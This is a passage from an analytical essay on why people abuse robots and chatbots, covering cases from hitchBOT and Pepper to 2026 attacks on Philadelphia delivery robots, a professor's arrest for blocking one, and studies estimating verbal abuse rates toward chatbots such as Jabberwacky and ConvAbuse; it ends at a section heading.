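Counting words is a crude method because it misses sarcasm and negation. Words linked to trust became slightly more common after the attack, partly because people made ironic jokes about the "city of brotherly love". People who called the attack murder may also have been joking or trying to get retweets. People who wrote to the robot's Twitter account were also more likely than most to care about the robot.

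A few users celebrated, including one who wrote that hitchBOT "was a smug bastard and deserved to die". This user attributed a personality to the robot and used it to justify the robot's destruction. Most of the children who attacked Robovie in Osaka similarly described it as human-like. Giving a robot a character can make people dislike it as well as feel sorry for it.

### A phone shop and a car park

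About five weeks after the attack on hitchBOT, a 60-year-old man kicked and damaged a Pepper robot in a SoftBank shop in Japan. Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank had introduced that summer, was supposed to understand and respond to human emotions. Roberts (2015) reports in *Drunk man arrested in latest outburst of anti-robot violence* that the man was drunk. According to Japanese news reports at the time, he told police that a shop assistant's attitude had made him angry.

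If he was telling the truth, "anti-robot violence" is the wrong description. A person had provoked him, and he took his anger out on something that belonged to the shop and couldn't hit back. We don't know whether he would have kicked a display stand if Pepper had not been there. His explanation is also self-serving, since blaming rude service sounds better than admitting he felt like kicking a robot.

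In 2017, police in California arrested a drunken man who had knocked over a K5, a wheeled security robot made by Knightscope that uses cameras to patrol places such as car parks. The robot weighs well over 100 kg, so he is unlikely to have toppled it by stumbling into it. His motive is unclear, as is whether anything the robot did provoked him.

Other attacks on Knightscope robots had more obvious motives. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that people in San Francisco knocked one over and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter used it to monitor homeless people. According to Knightscope, an intruder fleeing a healthcare centre drove over another. The people in San Francisco may have resented the surveillance, and the intruder may have wanted to destroy evidence or just get away. We can't infer the California man's motive from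 either case.

Alcohol is the only thing the Pepper and K5 arrests have in common, but two cases are too few to show how often drink is involved. Drunk attackers may also be overrepresented in reported cases because they are easier to catch and more newsworthy. Alcohol could support an explanation based on circumstances, since being drunk is temporary, or one based on the person, since some people become aggressive whenever they drink and others hardly ever do. Knowing whether either man had a history of drunken violence toward people or property would help to distinguish between these explanations.

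A security robot can also provoke people by doing its job. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* describes a Daxbot robot in Tempe, Arizona, that ordered people to leave the premises. Adam Pioth posted a viral video of an onlooker outwitting it. He visited the robots often, noticed when they stopped shouting that he was trespassing, and said goodbye to his "friend" on Instagram once they had gone. Orders that a robot can't enforce may attract the people they are meant to drive away, as polite requests seem to have done with the children in Osaka.

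### A demonstration and a hospital

Salvini and colleagues watched people interact with robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people in particular reacted with extreme curiosity and, "quite often", aggression. That phrase is too vague to compare with other studies. A demonstration is also an unusual setting because it encourages people to test what a robot can do, and a teenager who shoves one may be testing it.

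There is little sign that abuse has seriously hindered the use of security robots, although Salvini and colleagues feared it could do so for robots in public. In an investigation that 404 Media published, Proof News found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The officials who explained why cited a lack of funding, navigation problems and a failure to detect any crime. None mentioned vandalism, but several other officials did not reply.

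Strait and colleagues mention a hospital robot that some staff locked away. The case comes from a 2008 ethnographic study by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, who observed and interviewed people at a hospital where an autonomous robot made deliveries. Staff on the postpartum wards, which care for women who have just given birth, made the robot part of their routine. On the medical wards, where staff had little tolerance for interruptions and the corridors were crowded and cluttered, the robot seemed to create more work than it saved, and staff resisted it.

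This is better evidence for a situational explanation than any of the news stories, because the robot and the employer were the same and the working conditions differed. Nurses do not end up on wards at random, so temperament could still play some part, but it would be strange if one type of ward had attracted most of the people who dislike robots. Locking the robot away stopped it from doing its job, but it is debatable whether this was abuse, because a nurse who shuts a machine in a cupboard to get a bed down the corridor has a practical reason that the man who kicked Pepper lacked.

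### Cookies in New Zealand

*Too good to be true*, the free-gift study, is the only one of these field observations that allows a comparison with a human. It tested whether people distrust offers that seem too generous. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, either a man in his twenties or a Nao robot on a table called out to passers-by and offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. An experimenter controlled the robot from a table a few metres away, with his back to the passers-by so that he looked like a student at work.

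As the first section described, 21 people stole cookies from the robot and nine touched it uninvited, while nobody did anything similar to the man. Nobody took the money. "Stealing" here meant taking a cookie before the robot had interacted with the person. The researchers judged 18 of the 21 thieves to be male.

The final sample included 116 people who accepted or refused the robot's offer and 108 who accepted or refused the man's. Another 388 noticed the robot and ignored it, compared with 17 who ignored the man. *Too good to be true* does not give an abuse rate, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. Between 21 and 30 people abused the robot, depending on how many both stole and touched, which is 4% to 6% of all recorded encounters with it. At the same rate, five to seven of the 125 people recorded with the man would have abused him, so it is unlikely to be just luck that nobody did.

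The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The man was guarding his own cookies, and few people steal from someone who is looking at them, whereas the robot seemed to be alone. The study therefore changed the level of supervision along with the kind of agent, and people might have taken just as many cookies from an unattended box with no robot. The presence of companions also complicates the comparison. Most people who were alone ignored the robot, so a large share of those who approached it were in groups, but the researchers had no such difficulty finding lone people to approach the man.

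The researchers suggest that Nao's submissiveness, height or novelty could have prompted the abuse, but say they cannot tell which. Leaving out a box of cookies without a robot would be a simple way to find out how much of the theft had to do with the robot. It would not explain why eight people kept pressing the power button, an act that has no equivalent with a human.

### An insult in a church

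*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes three days with a robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom that is also a tourist attraction. The robot, a Furhat tabletop head with a projected face, asked departing visitors survey questions and answered their questions about the building's history in six languages. Blair walked around the church taking notes. The team decided against filming because asking for consent would have made people behave unnaturally.

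One group of visitors steered the conversation further and further off topic. After consulting people at the church, the researchers had programmed the robot to end a conversation if a user repeatedly failed to ask about the building. When it ended this one, a member of the group called it "a whore". Blair and colleagues had not expected this in a place where people usually show respect. The choice of word is less surprising than the place, because the robot spoke with a feminine voice and users also direct sexualised insults at chatbots.

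The order of events is clearer than in the news stories because a researcher saw the incident. The group had apparently been testing the robot before it cut them off. Their behaviour triggered the refusal, and one of them responded with an insult, but they might have insulted the robot anyway. Ending the conversation by thanking them and saying it had to speak to other visitors might have avoided the insult, but nobody tried this.

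The notes also describe many children and adults touching the robot's face and head, despite a stand in front of it. The touching could have damaged the robot's motors, and the researchers stepped in once, when someone tried to roll the head. Most of the touching looks like curiosity. Visitors also tapped the microphone because they mistook it for a button, which is not abuse.

### What came before the abuse

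Commentators on these cases often suggest motives where none are known. The table separates the recorded circumstances from the explanations given afterwards.

| Case | Recorded circumstances | Explanation given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| hitchBOT, 2015 | Alone on a bench before dawn | Anger; theft; the character of Philadelphia |
| Pepper, 2015 | The man was drunk | Anger at a shop assistant, by his own account; hostility to robots, in a headline |
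| K5, 2017 | The man was drunk | Motive unclear |
| South Korea, 2010 | Curious young people at a demonstration | Motive unclear |
| Hospital, 2008 | Interruptions and crowded corridors on some wards | The robot cost those wards more than it helped |
| Nao, 2024 | Cookies within reach; no visible guard | Submissiveness, height or novelty |
| Church, 2025 | The robot had just ended the conversation | A robot is not among the things people revere in a church |

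Only the hospital and church observers recorded a robot doing something that might annoy a person. The hospital robot repeatedly got in the way, and the church robot refused to go on talking. An unattended robot gives people an opportunity to misbehave, but hundreds of students walked past Nao, so something else must have motivated the few who didn't. It is unknown whether that was hunger, a friend's dare or a habit of taking things.

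Even the church case is only weak evidence that ending a conversation provokes people. We would also need to know how often the robot ended conversations and how many users simply left. The evidence from the hospital's medical wards is weak for the same reason, since presumably not every nurse the robot interrupted locked it away.

In New Zealand, Nao's objections amused most of the people who heard them. The objections came after the first touch or theft, so they can't have caused it, but they probably prolonged some of the abuse. The students may have laughed because they could see that Nao, unlike a shopkeeper, had no way to call security.

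## Attacks on delivery robots and driverless taxis

Unlike the Nao in New Zealand, a pavement delivery robot can signal for help. If someone tries to break into one of the robots that deliver Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia, an alarm alerts a remote operator, who looks through the robot's sensors and decides what to do. But the operator can't physically intervene, and a kick takes about a second, so it can be over before the operator responds.

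According to Fox News, these robots, made by Avride, navigate with cameras and laser distance sensors (lidar) and travel at about 5 miles per hour. The customer unlocks the cargo hatch with a phone app. If a person steps in front of the robot, it stops and waits until the person has gone. Staff can take control remotely when something unusual happens.

Most of the features that make a delivery robot safe for pedestrians also make it easy to attack. It is slow enough for almost anyone to catch and low enough to push over, and according to The Business Times it can't stand up again by itself. It stops for anyone in its way, so a passer-by can block it as the children in Osaka blocked Robovie. Its cameras may help to identify an attacker afterwards, but they can't deter people who film their own attacks and post them online.

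### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Most of these attacks became public through video clips, so few reports give exact dates, and even fewer give names. Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* collects several from the winter and spring. In December 2025, two men in Leeds, England, threw a delivery robot into a bush. Some weeks or months later, a man in Los Angeles photographed one smeared with faeces and called it "the perfect microcosm of downtown LA today".

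Avride's robots started work in Philadelphia in the week of 10 March 2026, and the first video of people interfering with them is from that Saturday. 6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test* (2026) describes a man making "a playful kicking motion" behind a robot at a crossing while another man sat on it. Wilkins writes that late-night revellers kicked, sat on, humped and vandalised a robot that same weekend, just before St Patrick's Day. If both describe the same event, they differ on whether anyone kicked the robot.

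Two weeks later, two people kicked a robot twice at the entrance to a parking garage and knocked it over. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this happened around midnight on a Saturday, although the robots were supposed to stop work at 10 p.m. According to *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026), the two then set the robot back on its wheels. They presumably did not want the robots off the streets, or they would have left it lying there.

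That spring, people in Sheffield covered two Uber Eats robots in graffiti that included the words "off our streets". Starship Technologies, which made the robots, reported the damage to the police and blamed "a few people spoiling things for everyone else". Nobody has publicly identified those responsible. Their slogan suggests that they wanted the robots off the streets, but it doesn't mention jobs or AI.

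In Los Angeles, accounts linked to a group of influencers called Sigil Kult posted clips of an attack on a robot belonging to the company Coco. The Business Times lists other attacks from the year to October 2026. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and another man attacked one in the street. The list gives a motive only for the three men in Sacramento, who captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI".

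Some of these attackers had companions, as most of the children in Osaka did, but others seem to have acted alone, including the man in Miami and the one who kicked the robot that Jag Gonzalez had rescued. Video clips probably make group attacks look more common than they are, because an attack by one person on an empty street is unlikely to appear in the news unless a security camera records it.

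Some attackers may act mainly for an audience. Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site, calls the pursuit of attention and likes on social media "a big motivator". That explanation is plausible for Sigil Kult and the men in Sacramento, but it doesn't fit the pair at the parking garage, whose attack became public only because a karaoke-taxi company's security cameras recorded it.

### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

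On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot". They found Carolyn Marvin, 78, a retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, standing in front of an Uber Eats robot. She had noticed it as she left a flu shot appointment. According to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), she had been blocking the robots whenever she had time and wasn't sure how often she had done it. The officers asked her to let the robot finish its delivery. She repeatedly refused, and they handcuffed and arrested her while a small crowd watched.

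Marvin told PhillyVoice that she was protesting against "corporations that displace human delivery workers" for profit. She also likes talking with passers-by who stop to ask what she is doing.

The police went to investigate mischief, which usually means property damage, but Marvin had not damaged anything. They instead gave her a criminal violation notice for disorderly conduct, as Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) reports. She said she would fight the notice, according to KYW Newsradio's *Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot* (2026). News reports that October gave no outcome. At the end of the month, Sottile's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026) reported that she planned to block a robot again.

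Her defence is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and assembly and which she used to teach a course on. She told Sottile she had thought she "had more rights than the robot did". American courts strongly protect demonstrations on public pavements, so she would have an easy case if the police had arrested her for holding a placard beside the robot. But courts also let cities punish people for physically blocking the way, as long as the rule applies regardless of their message. Marvin says she takes care not to obstruct pedestrians. If so, she blocked only a company's robot, and her case may depend on whether a person has to make way for one.

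Marvin's action was obstruction, but it is harder to decide whether it was also abuse. Most people would call it harassment if she had stood in front of a human courier and refused to move until the police came, but they would call it a picket, even if an illegal one, if she had stood in front of a lorry outside a factory during a strike.

The picketer is the better comparison because her dispute is with the company. She protests in daylight, explains herself to anyone who asks, leaves the robot undamaged and stays when the police arrive. She would have no reason to continue if Uber went back to human couriers. A teenager who blocks a robot to see what it does doesn't care which company uses it, and would probably stop if the robot did nothing entertaining.

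The two attacks that came with slogans are less clear. Whoever painted the robots in Sheffield left a message for the public but also damaged the robots and did not stay to answer for it, so the act could be both protest and vandalism. The Sacramento caption is weaker evidence, because the men may have written it only to attract viewers. Marvin did the same thing for months, which is much better evidence of her motive than anything she said after her arrest.

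Protest can still harm people. Someone was waiting for the food in the robot, and one online critic objected that Marvin might be delaying medicine. Another commenter thought she should have destroyed the robot, though she shows no sign of wanting to.

Her behaviour also makes it harder to separate circumstances from character. She blocked robots many times over several months, as an explanation based on character would predict. But this consistency seems to reflect a lasting opinion about employment, and there is no evidence that she is unkind to people. Repeatedly interfering with robots is therefore not enough to show that someone is aggressive.

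### Jobs, pavements, injuries and cameras

Drivers and couriers, whose jobs are at stake, have tried to slow automation through politics. *Uber, Fearing Getting Uber-ed, Finally Sides With Driver Unions* (Dellinger, 2026) describes an Atlanta union that wants a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each driverless taxi ride to help drivers move to other work. Uber fought its drivers' attempts to unionise, but it now has reason to fear rival robotaxi fleets and reportedly backed a New Jersey proposal to require a human driver on at least 85% of a robotaxi service's trips.

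Delivery robots also create some work. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has offered its drivers about $5 to collect an order from a restaurant and load it into a robot, according to *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* (Gil, 2026). In *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin found that restaurant staff in Seoul had to carry food out to the robots and answer a constantly beeping app, while human riders came in and took the order. They conclude that delivery robots rearrange human work rather than replace it. This may be true only of the early stages of deployment. The robots they studied belonged to state-supported projects in which paid operators followed them through the streets, and a company hoping to save money on couriers would not pay for that indefinitely.

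Many people with no stake in those jobs object to sharing the pavement with delivery robots. On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly swerved in front of Mark Chaney, a man with cerebral palsy, as he rode his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. It then braked, and the two collided. Harter (2025), in *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*, reports that Chaney's video got more than 26 million views in under two weeks and caused a fierce backlash against the company. One Chicago ward banned the robots after residents voted overwhelmingly to keep them out, according to the technology site Futurism.

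A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had written about robots in supermarkets and restaurants before, but the ones on the pavement creeped her out because she could avoid a private business but not the street.

Serve's co-founder, MJ Burk Chun, seems to agree with the critics in principle. "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," she told Fortune (2025). But in Seoul, Cheon and Shin report in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), pedestrians consistently had to give way and the robots rarely moved aside. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking to pass. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege".

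Some people have also reported injuries. In April 2026 a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a Philadelphia street corner. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she kicked it in a "knee-jerk reaction" and that it came at her once or twice more. She later said it had run over her foot and scratched her leg, but she was otherwise fine. The New York Sun reports that a woman in Arizona is suing a robot company over being hit repeatedly, and that a cyclist in New Jersey plans to sue Uber.

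Two robots from different companies also crashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that Coco told journalists its crash was not a sensor malfunction and that it had instructed its remote operators never to drive through bus shelters. This suggests a person was steering. Coco also said its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries without another incident of this kind.

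In the newest complaint, lawsuits in Chicago allege that delivery robots secretly scan people's faces with their cameras and share the data with AI companies without consent (Charles, 2026, *Food Delivery Robots In Illinois Accused Of Scanning People's Faces*). No court has tested these allegations yet. Robots need cameras to avoid running into people, but they can do that without identifying anyone.

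The timing in Philadelphia counts against treating all these grievances as the motive for the attacks. People were sitting on the robots within days of their launch, before the machines could have taken much work from local couriers or injured many pedestrians. There were also few robots on the streets, and the Inquirer's columnist saw three in nine hours of walking around Chinatown and Center City that month.

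Residents might resent the robots because they resent AI more generally. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 80% of Americans had concerns about AI. Such a common concern can't by itself explain why a few people kick robots while most walk past. It may better explain why so many viewers enjoy videos of the attacks, and their approval could encourage more attacks.

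Gordon-Washington's kick is different because the provocation was physical and immediate. She may be an ordinary pedestrian who would never have touched a robot unprovoked. Oravec suggests that self-defence may become a critical issue in some attacks on robots, especially when the robots seem to be malfunctioning. This kick was a minor example, and it would be harsh to call it abuse.

### Comparison with the machine wreckers

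Oravec compares the view of robots as an alien "other" with the outlook of the machine wreckers of past centuries. The best known, the Luddites, broke into factories in the north of England in the early 1800s and destroyed textile machinery they feared would take their jobs. Philip Dames, who directs a robotics laboratory at Temple University in Philadelphia, made the same comparison to the Inquirer.

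The comparison with the Luddites fits Marvin's reasons better than the attackers' behaviour. The Luddites were largely workers in the trade, they organised, and they chose machines belonging to particular employers. None of the known attackers of 2026 has turned out to be a courier. The pair in Philadelphia put their robot back on its wheels, whereas the Luddites meant to destroy the machines they attacked. Marvin shares the Luddites' concern about jobs, but she doesn't break anything and her own job was never at risk.

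Oravec's point about imitation fits the recent cases more closely. She argues that videos of attacks let viewers take part vicariously and may lead some to copy them. Philadelphians responded to the delivery robots online with remarks such as "Be the hitchbot attacker you want to see in the world". That post shows that people remembered the earlier attack, but not that anyone attacked a robot because of it. Establishing copying would require evidence that attacks became more frequent after a popular video in places where the number of robots stayed the same.

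She also recommends calling some attacks "hate crimes" or "hate incidents", in public discussion and perhaps in future laws, because these terms would help identify a general antagonism toward robots as autonomous and intelligent entities. There is some evidence of such antagonism. "Clanker", a term from *Star Wars*, has become a slur for AI technology, and schoolchildren in Philadelphia have shouted it at a delivery robot.

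But the law punishes hate crimes more severely than other crimes mainly because they frighten everyone in the victim's group. Kicking one delivery robot doesn't frighten other robots. A hate-crime law for robots might also treat Marvin, who openly targets robots because they are robots, as a worse offender than a drunk who kicks whatever is nearest. It would be simpler to record the stated motive and charge people for the damage.

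### Curiosity and help

Avride attributes most interference to curiosity. It told Fox News that people go through "a known and expected phase" of testing a new robot, for example by stepping in front of it, and that they usually satisfy their curiosity "within a minute or so" and move on. The company said the few cases of vandalism in Philadelphia had not changed its plans to expand, and a spokeswoman later denied that the city had "an exceptional level" of vandalism.

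Avride has a commercial interest in attributing this behavior to curiosity, but it also has recordings of thousands of ordinary encounters that never make the news. Its claim that people lose interest within a minute or so could be checked if it published how long those encounters last. Curiosity could explain why a man sat on a robot a few days after the launch, but it is a poor explanation for the Sheffield graffiti or for throwing a robot off a bridge.

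If novelty causes most of the interference, incidents should become rarer in each city as people get used to the robots. Marvin's protests don't fit this pattern, since she was still blocking robots seven months after they arrived. The attacks that Wilkins and The Business Times list don't show whether novelty is the main cause, because the number of robots was growing at the same time.

An Inquirer reporter who followed one robot in Philadelphia for an hour saw a range of reactions. A dog barked at it. A man patted it and said, "I love you, man," and a woman muttered that it was "creepy as hell". Then a large group of middle-school-age children surrounded it, shouting "Clanker!", and the robot stopped. An adult shooed them away and cleared a path. Groups of unsupervised children were also the main problem in Osaka.

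Many people help the robots without being asked. Philadelphians have freed stuck robots, and Jag Gonzalez, who tried to stop the kicking in Los Angeles, had previously set other robots upright. But helping can become frustrating. The Star (2022) describes bystanders on a Los Angeles campus who moved a pile of electric scooters out of several delivery robots' way, then grew irritated when the robots did not respond. Futurism mentions a man who berated a robot after it asked him to press the button at a pedestrian crossing.

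Cheon and Shin's work in Seoul is useful because they observed everyday encounters with robots rather than starting from attacks. They spent more than 120 hours in two districts, walking alongside the robots and interviewing people who worked and lived nearby. In the crowded business district, almost nobody stopped to look at the robots, which were about knee-high, and people on their phones often nearly walked into them. In the quieter district, office workers and residents paused to watch.

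Pedestrians in both districts kept their distance from one another but touched the robots freely and fiddled with their antennas. In the quieter district, some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants while they waited for their own orders. Cheon and Shin attribute this to a lack of social norms for treating robots, and say people saw no problem with touching one without permission. The people in Seoul may have thought of the robot as more like a vending machine than a stranger's bag. It is hard to call opening the compartments abuse without evidence that they meant to take or spoil the food.

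The incidents in Seoul were much milder than the attacks in American cities. Korean manners may explain some of the difference, but so may the conditions in which the robots worked. The Seoul robots ran on weekdays from nine to four, whereas Philadelphia's worked until ten at night and at least one was still out at midnight on a Saturday. The Seoul companies also had employees follow their robots in ordinary clothes to blend into the crowd. These employees could not have deterred people who didn't notice them, but they could step in if something went wrong. Running the same robots at night would help show how much of the difference is due to culture and how much to opportunity.

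### Driverless taxis

People attack Waymo's driverless taxis even though they are full-sized cars with no eyes or names and are not meant to seem like characters. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and set it on fire with a firework. People burned five more during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025.

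People also block driverless taxis, sometimes to protest against the company and sometimes to harass a passenger. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a car without damaging it by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A year later, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car would not drive on while they stood there, which helped them harass her.

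The attacks on taxis show that people will attack a machine in public even if it doesn't look human or have a face. People have also kicked delivery robots, which have friendly LED eyes that blink and wink. One that collided with a car in May 2026 responded by displaying heart-shaped eyes, according to 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026). Ryan Calo's suggestion that driverless cars are easier to attack because they lack humanity may still be right, but if so, we would expect a face to protect delivery robots.

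Human likeness might affect how people attack a machine more than whether they attack it. The man who told a delivery robot "You suck" and the revellers in Philadelphia who humped one both treated the robots as if they could be humiliated. The crowds in San Francisco and Los Angeles burned driverless taxis, as crowds sometimes do with ordinary cars. But size could also explain much of this difference, because a delivery robot is low enough to sit on and, unlike a taxi, light enough to throw into a bush.

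Delivery robots and driverless taxis share several features unrelated to human likeness. They stop for anyone who stands in front of them, they belong to large companies, and they have no driver who might shout, drive off or get out. An attacker therefore risks less than he would with a human courier or cab driver, whatever he thinks the machine is. This favours a situational explanation of why the machines are easy targets, but it doesn't explain why so few passers-by attack them.

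An operator could test how a face affects abuse by switching off the eyes on a random half of its delivery robots for a few months. The robots in both groups would have the same size, speed and routes, unlike delivery robots and taxis. If people kicked the robots without eyes just as often but insulted them less, the face would matter mainly to people who wanted something to humiliate.

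## Verbal abuse of chatbots and voice assistants

People can only abuse a chatbot in words, and its operator usually keeps a log of everything users type. The log includes polite messages too, so researchers can work out what share was abusive. They can't do that for most attacks on robots. A passer-by who swears at a delivery robot, for example, leaves no record unless somebody is filming.

Published estimates of the share of verbal abuse range from about 1% to 30%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted, and one of the most cited figures does not measure abuse in general.

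### Jabberwacky and the 11% figure

Later researchers attribute the finding of an 11% abuse rate to De Angeli and Brahnam's *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (2008). The figure seems to come from a single day's log that De Angeli and Carpenter had analysed a few years earlier in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*.

The log came from Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot that went online in 1997. It learned by storing what users typed and reusing it in later conversations. It often claimed to be human because most of the people it learned from had said the same, and it sometimes accused users of being robots.

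De Angeli and Carpenter examined 136 English conversations with a chatbot from Monday 22 November 2004. Fourteen of them, which they give as 11%, were mainly about hard-core sex. Harsh abuse was normal in those fourteen, but the 11% leaves out conversations that were abusive without being mainly about sex.

The sampling also affects the 11% figure for conversations about sex. The researchers included every conversation in which the user typed more than 20 messages, but only some of the shorter ones. Long conversations therefore made up more than two thirds of the sample, although they came from only about a fifth of that day's recorded visits. The conversations about sex averaged ten turns, while users in the whole sample typed an average of 41 messages. If most of the sexual conversations were short, their true share that day was probably higher.

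The researchers also listed the 147 nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed most often in the same log, and found that about 10% of the words on the list were offensive. Times Higher Education misreported this as 10% of all the words used. The most common swear word appeared 70 times in about 12,000 sentences, slightly less often than "love".

De Angeli and Carpenter suggested that users saw themselves as masters and the chatbot as a slave, which made abuse a social norm in this setting rather than antisocial behaviour. One user called Jabberwacky a slave while demanding its name. De Angeli told Times Higher Education that users sometimes seemed to feel that machines threatened humanity and needed "to be put in their place".

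That is a lot to infer from one day's conversations, and some of the abuse had a simpler cause. Users called Jabberwacky a liar 22 times, usually after it gave them inconsistent answers. It also insisted it was human and accused users of being the robot. This behavior would annoy many people who have no views about machines and humanity.

The researchers also compared the log with their own small study, in which people talked to a chatbot for a week and handed in their conversations. Abuse was rarer and milder in that study. Its users and chatbot differed from those in the log, but it is plausible that users swore less because they knew researchers would read what they wrote.

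### A keyword search of 600,000 conversations

For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser searched 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States for abusive keywords. They found abuse in about 5% of the corpus, most of it sexually explicit. For comparison, they cited 11% from the Jabberwacky log of fifteen years earlier and 30% from the chatbot developer Steve Worswick.

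The 11% is the share of conversations mainly about one subject, and the 5% depends on a list of words, so these figures don't show that abuse became rarer. Two years later, a paper co-written by the same two researchers summarised the earlier research as showing that "5-30% of user utterances" are abusive. An utterance is a single message, so this treats a share of conversations as if it were a share of messages. If one message in a conversation of twenty is abusive, the whole conversation counts as abusive, but only 5% of its messages are.

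A keyword search also wrongly flags people who swear for emphasis, and it misses abuse such as "I think you should quit your job", which contains no offensive word.

### ConvAbuse

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) tried to solve this problem in *ConvAbuse* by having people read the messages. They collected conversations between members of the public and three very different systems.

| System | Purpose | Dates of conversations | Choice of examples | Abusive labels |
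|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Open-ended conversation by voice, in an Amazon Alexa competition | 2017–2018 | Sampled by keyword | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | Imitation of a psychotherapist, by text | 2002–2007 | Sampled by keyword | 21.2% |
| CarbonBot | Promoting carbon offsets for flights, on Facebook Messenger | 2019–2020 | All messages | 6.7% |

Reading every conversation with Alana and ELIZA would have taken too long, and a purely random sample would have contained little abuse. The researchers therefore combined a list of 265 patterns for profanities with 1,532 terms from a database of hate speech. They sorted conversations into six groups by the share of sentences containing a listed term (0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25%) and drew messages at random from each group. Including conversations with no listed terms gave them a chance of finding abuse that a keyword search would miss.

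Eight gender studies students then rated the messages, with at least three of them rating each one. They saw the user's message, the system's message before it and one earlier turn from each side. They chose a score from this scale:

- **+1** for a message that was not abusive
- **0** for an ambiguous one
- **−1** for an impolite or mildly offensive message that was still conversational
- **−2** for an insulting or aggressive one
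- **−3** for a strongly abusive one, such as an incitement to violence or an attempt to demean the target

They also recorded the type of abuse, its target and whether it was explicit. This produced 20,710 ratings of 6,837 examples. Of these examples, 27% were rated abusive by at least one student and about 18% by a majority. The table's percentages are shares of all individual ratings, so the overall figure of 20% falls between the two.

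The students agreed fairly well about whether a message was abusive, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less about how severe it was (0.46) and little about whether it was explicit (0.26). Some took "wtf" as abuse of the system and others as surprise. All eight were about the same age and were studying a subject that deals with sexism, so a different group might have judged the messages differently.

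### Why 27% is not the rate of abuse

The 27.2% for Alana and the 21.2% for ELIZA come from samples that the researchers deliberately weighted toward likely abuse, which can greatly inflate the rate. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's conversations contain no listed words, and 1% of the messages in them are abusive. In the other 5% of conversations, 20% of the messages are abusive. The true rate is just under 2%. If a researcher takes equal numbers of messages from six strata, only one of which has no listed words, about 17% of the sample will be abusive.

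Cercas Curry and colleagues found that their samples were not heavily biased toward typical keywords. This check covered only the samples' vocabulary, so it does not show that the percentages apply to all users.

CarbonBot is different because the students rated everything its users typed, so its 6.7% is a real share of the ratings for that chatbot. It would be unwise to apply the figure to other chatbots, because many of CarbonBot's users seem to have been climate change deniers looking for an argument. When CarbonBot told one user that it did not have to put up with abuse, the user compared it to the fraudster Bernie Madoff and swore at it.

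None of the three percentages is a share of users. A few people who swore in every message could produce the same total as many people who swore once. The difference matters for deciding whether abuse comes from unusual people or from ordinary people in a bad mood.

### Sexual harassment and the gender of chatbots

ConvAbuse found that 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself. By comparison, only about 47% of the offensive messages in one well-known Twitter collection were aimed at the recipient. Sexual harassment accounted for about 40% of the abuse of the three systems, sexism for 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence for 12%. Racism, homophobia and the other types each accounted for less than 5%.

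Insults about intelligence were also the mildest. The students gave 53% of them a score of −1, compared with 37% of the sexual harassment and 17% of the sexism. This matters when deciding whether calling a chatbot stupid is abuse or only a rude complaint about the product. A message such as "I wanna see you naked" is hard to read as a complaint about a wrong answer. Excluding everything scored −1 would remove about half the insults about intelligence but leave most of the sexual harassment.

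Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexist and sexual abuse than CarbonBot, which had no gender, or ELIZA, which had a female name but no voice. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not be enough to evoke strong gender stereotypes. They add that the result agrees with a 2012 finding by Brahnam and De Angeli that female chatbots received more sexualised abuse than male ones.

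However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of gender. Alana's users spoke aloud to a device made for casual conversation, CarbonBot's were reading about air travel, and ELIZA's were typing to an imitation therapist more than a decade earlier. Any of these differences could change how often people bring up sex. None of the three systems was male, so the data can't show whether a male voice would have reduced the abuse of Alana.

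The users' gender is also unknown. The students told the researchers that they generally imagined a white heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise. Their assumption is not evidence of who sent the messages, though it may be right for most of them, and it could have made some ambiguous remarks look more threatening.

A better test would randomly give the same chatbot a male or female voice and change nothing else. Even without such a test, there is reason to take the pattern seriously. Cercas Curry and colleagues worry that the abusive messages copy the harassment women receive, and that a submissive reply in a woman's voice reinforces the stereotype behind that harassment. They do not argue that abusing a program is wrong in itself.

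### SimSimi and ChatGPT

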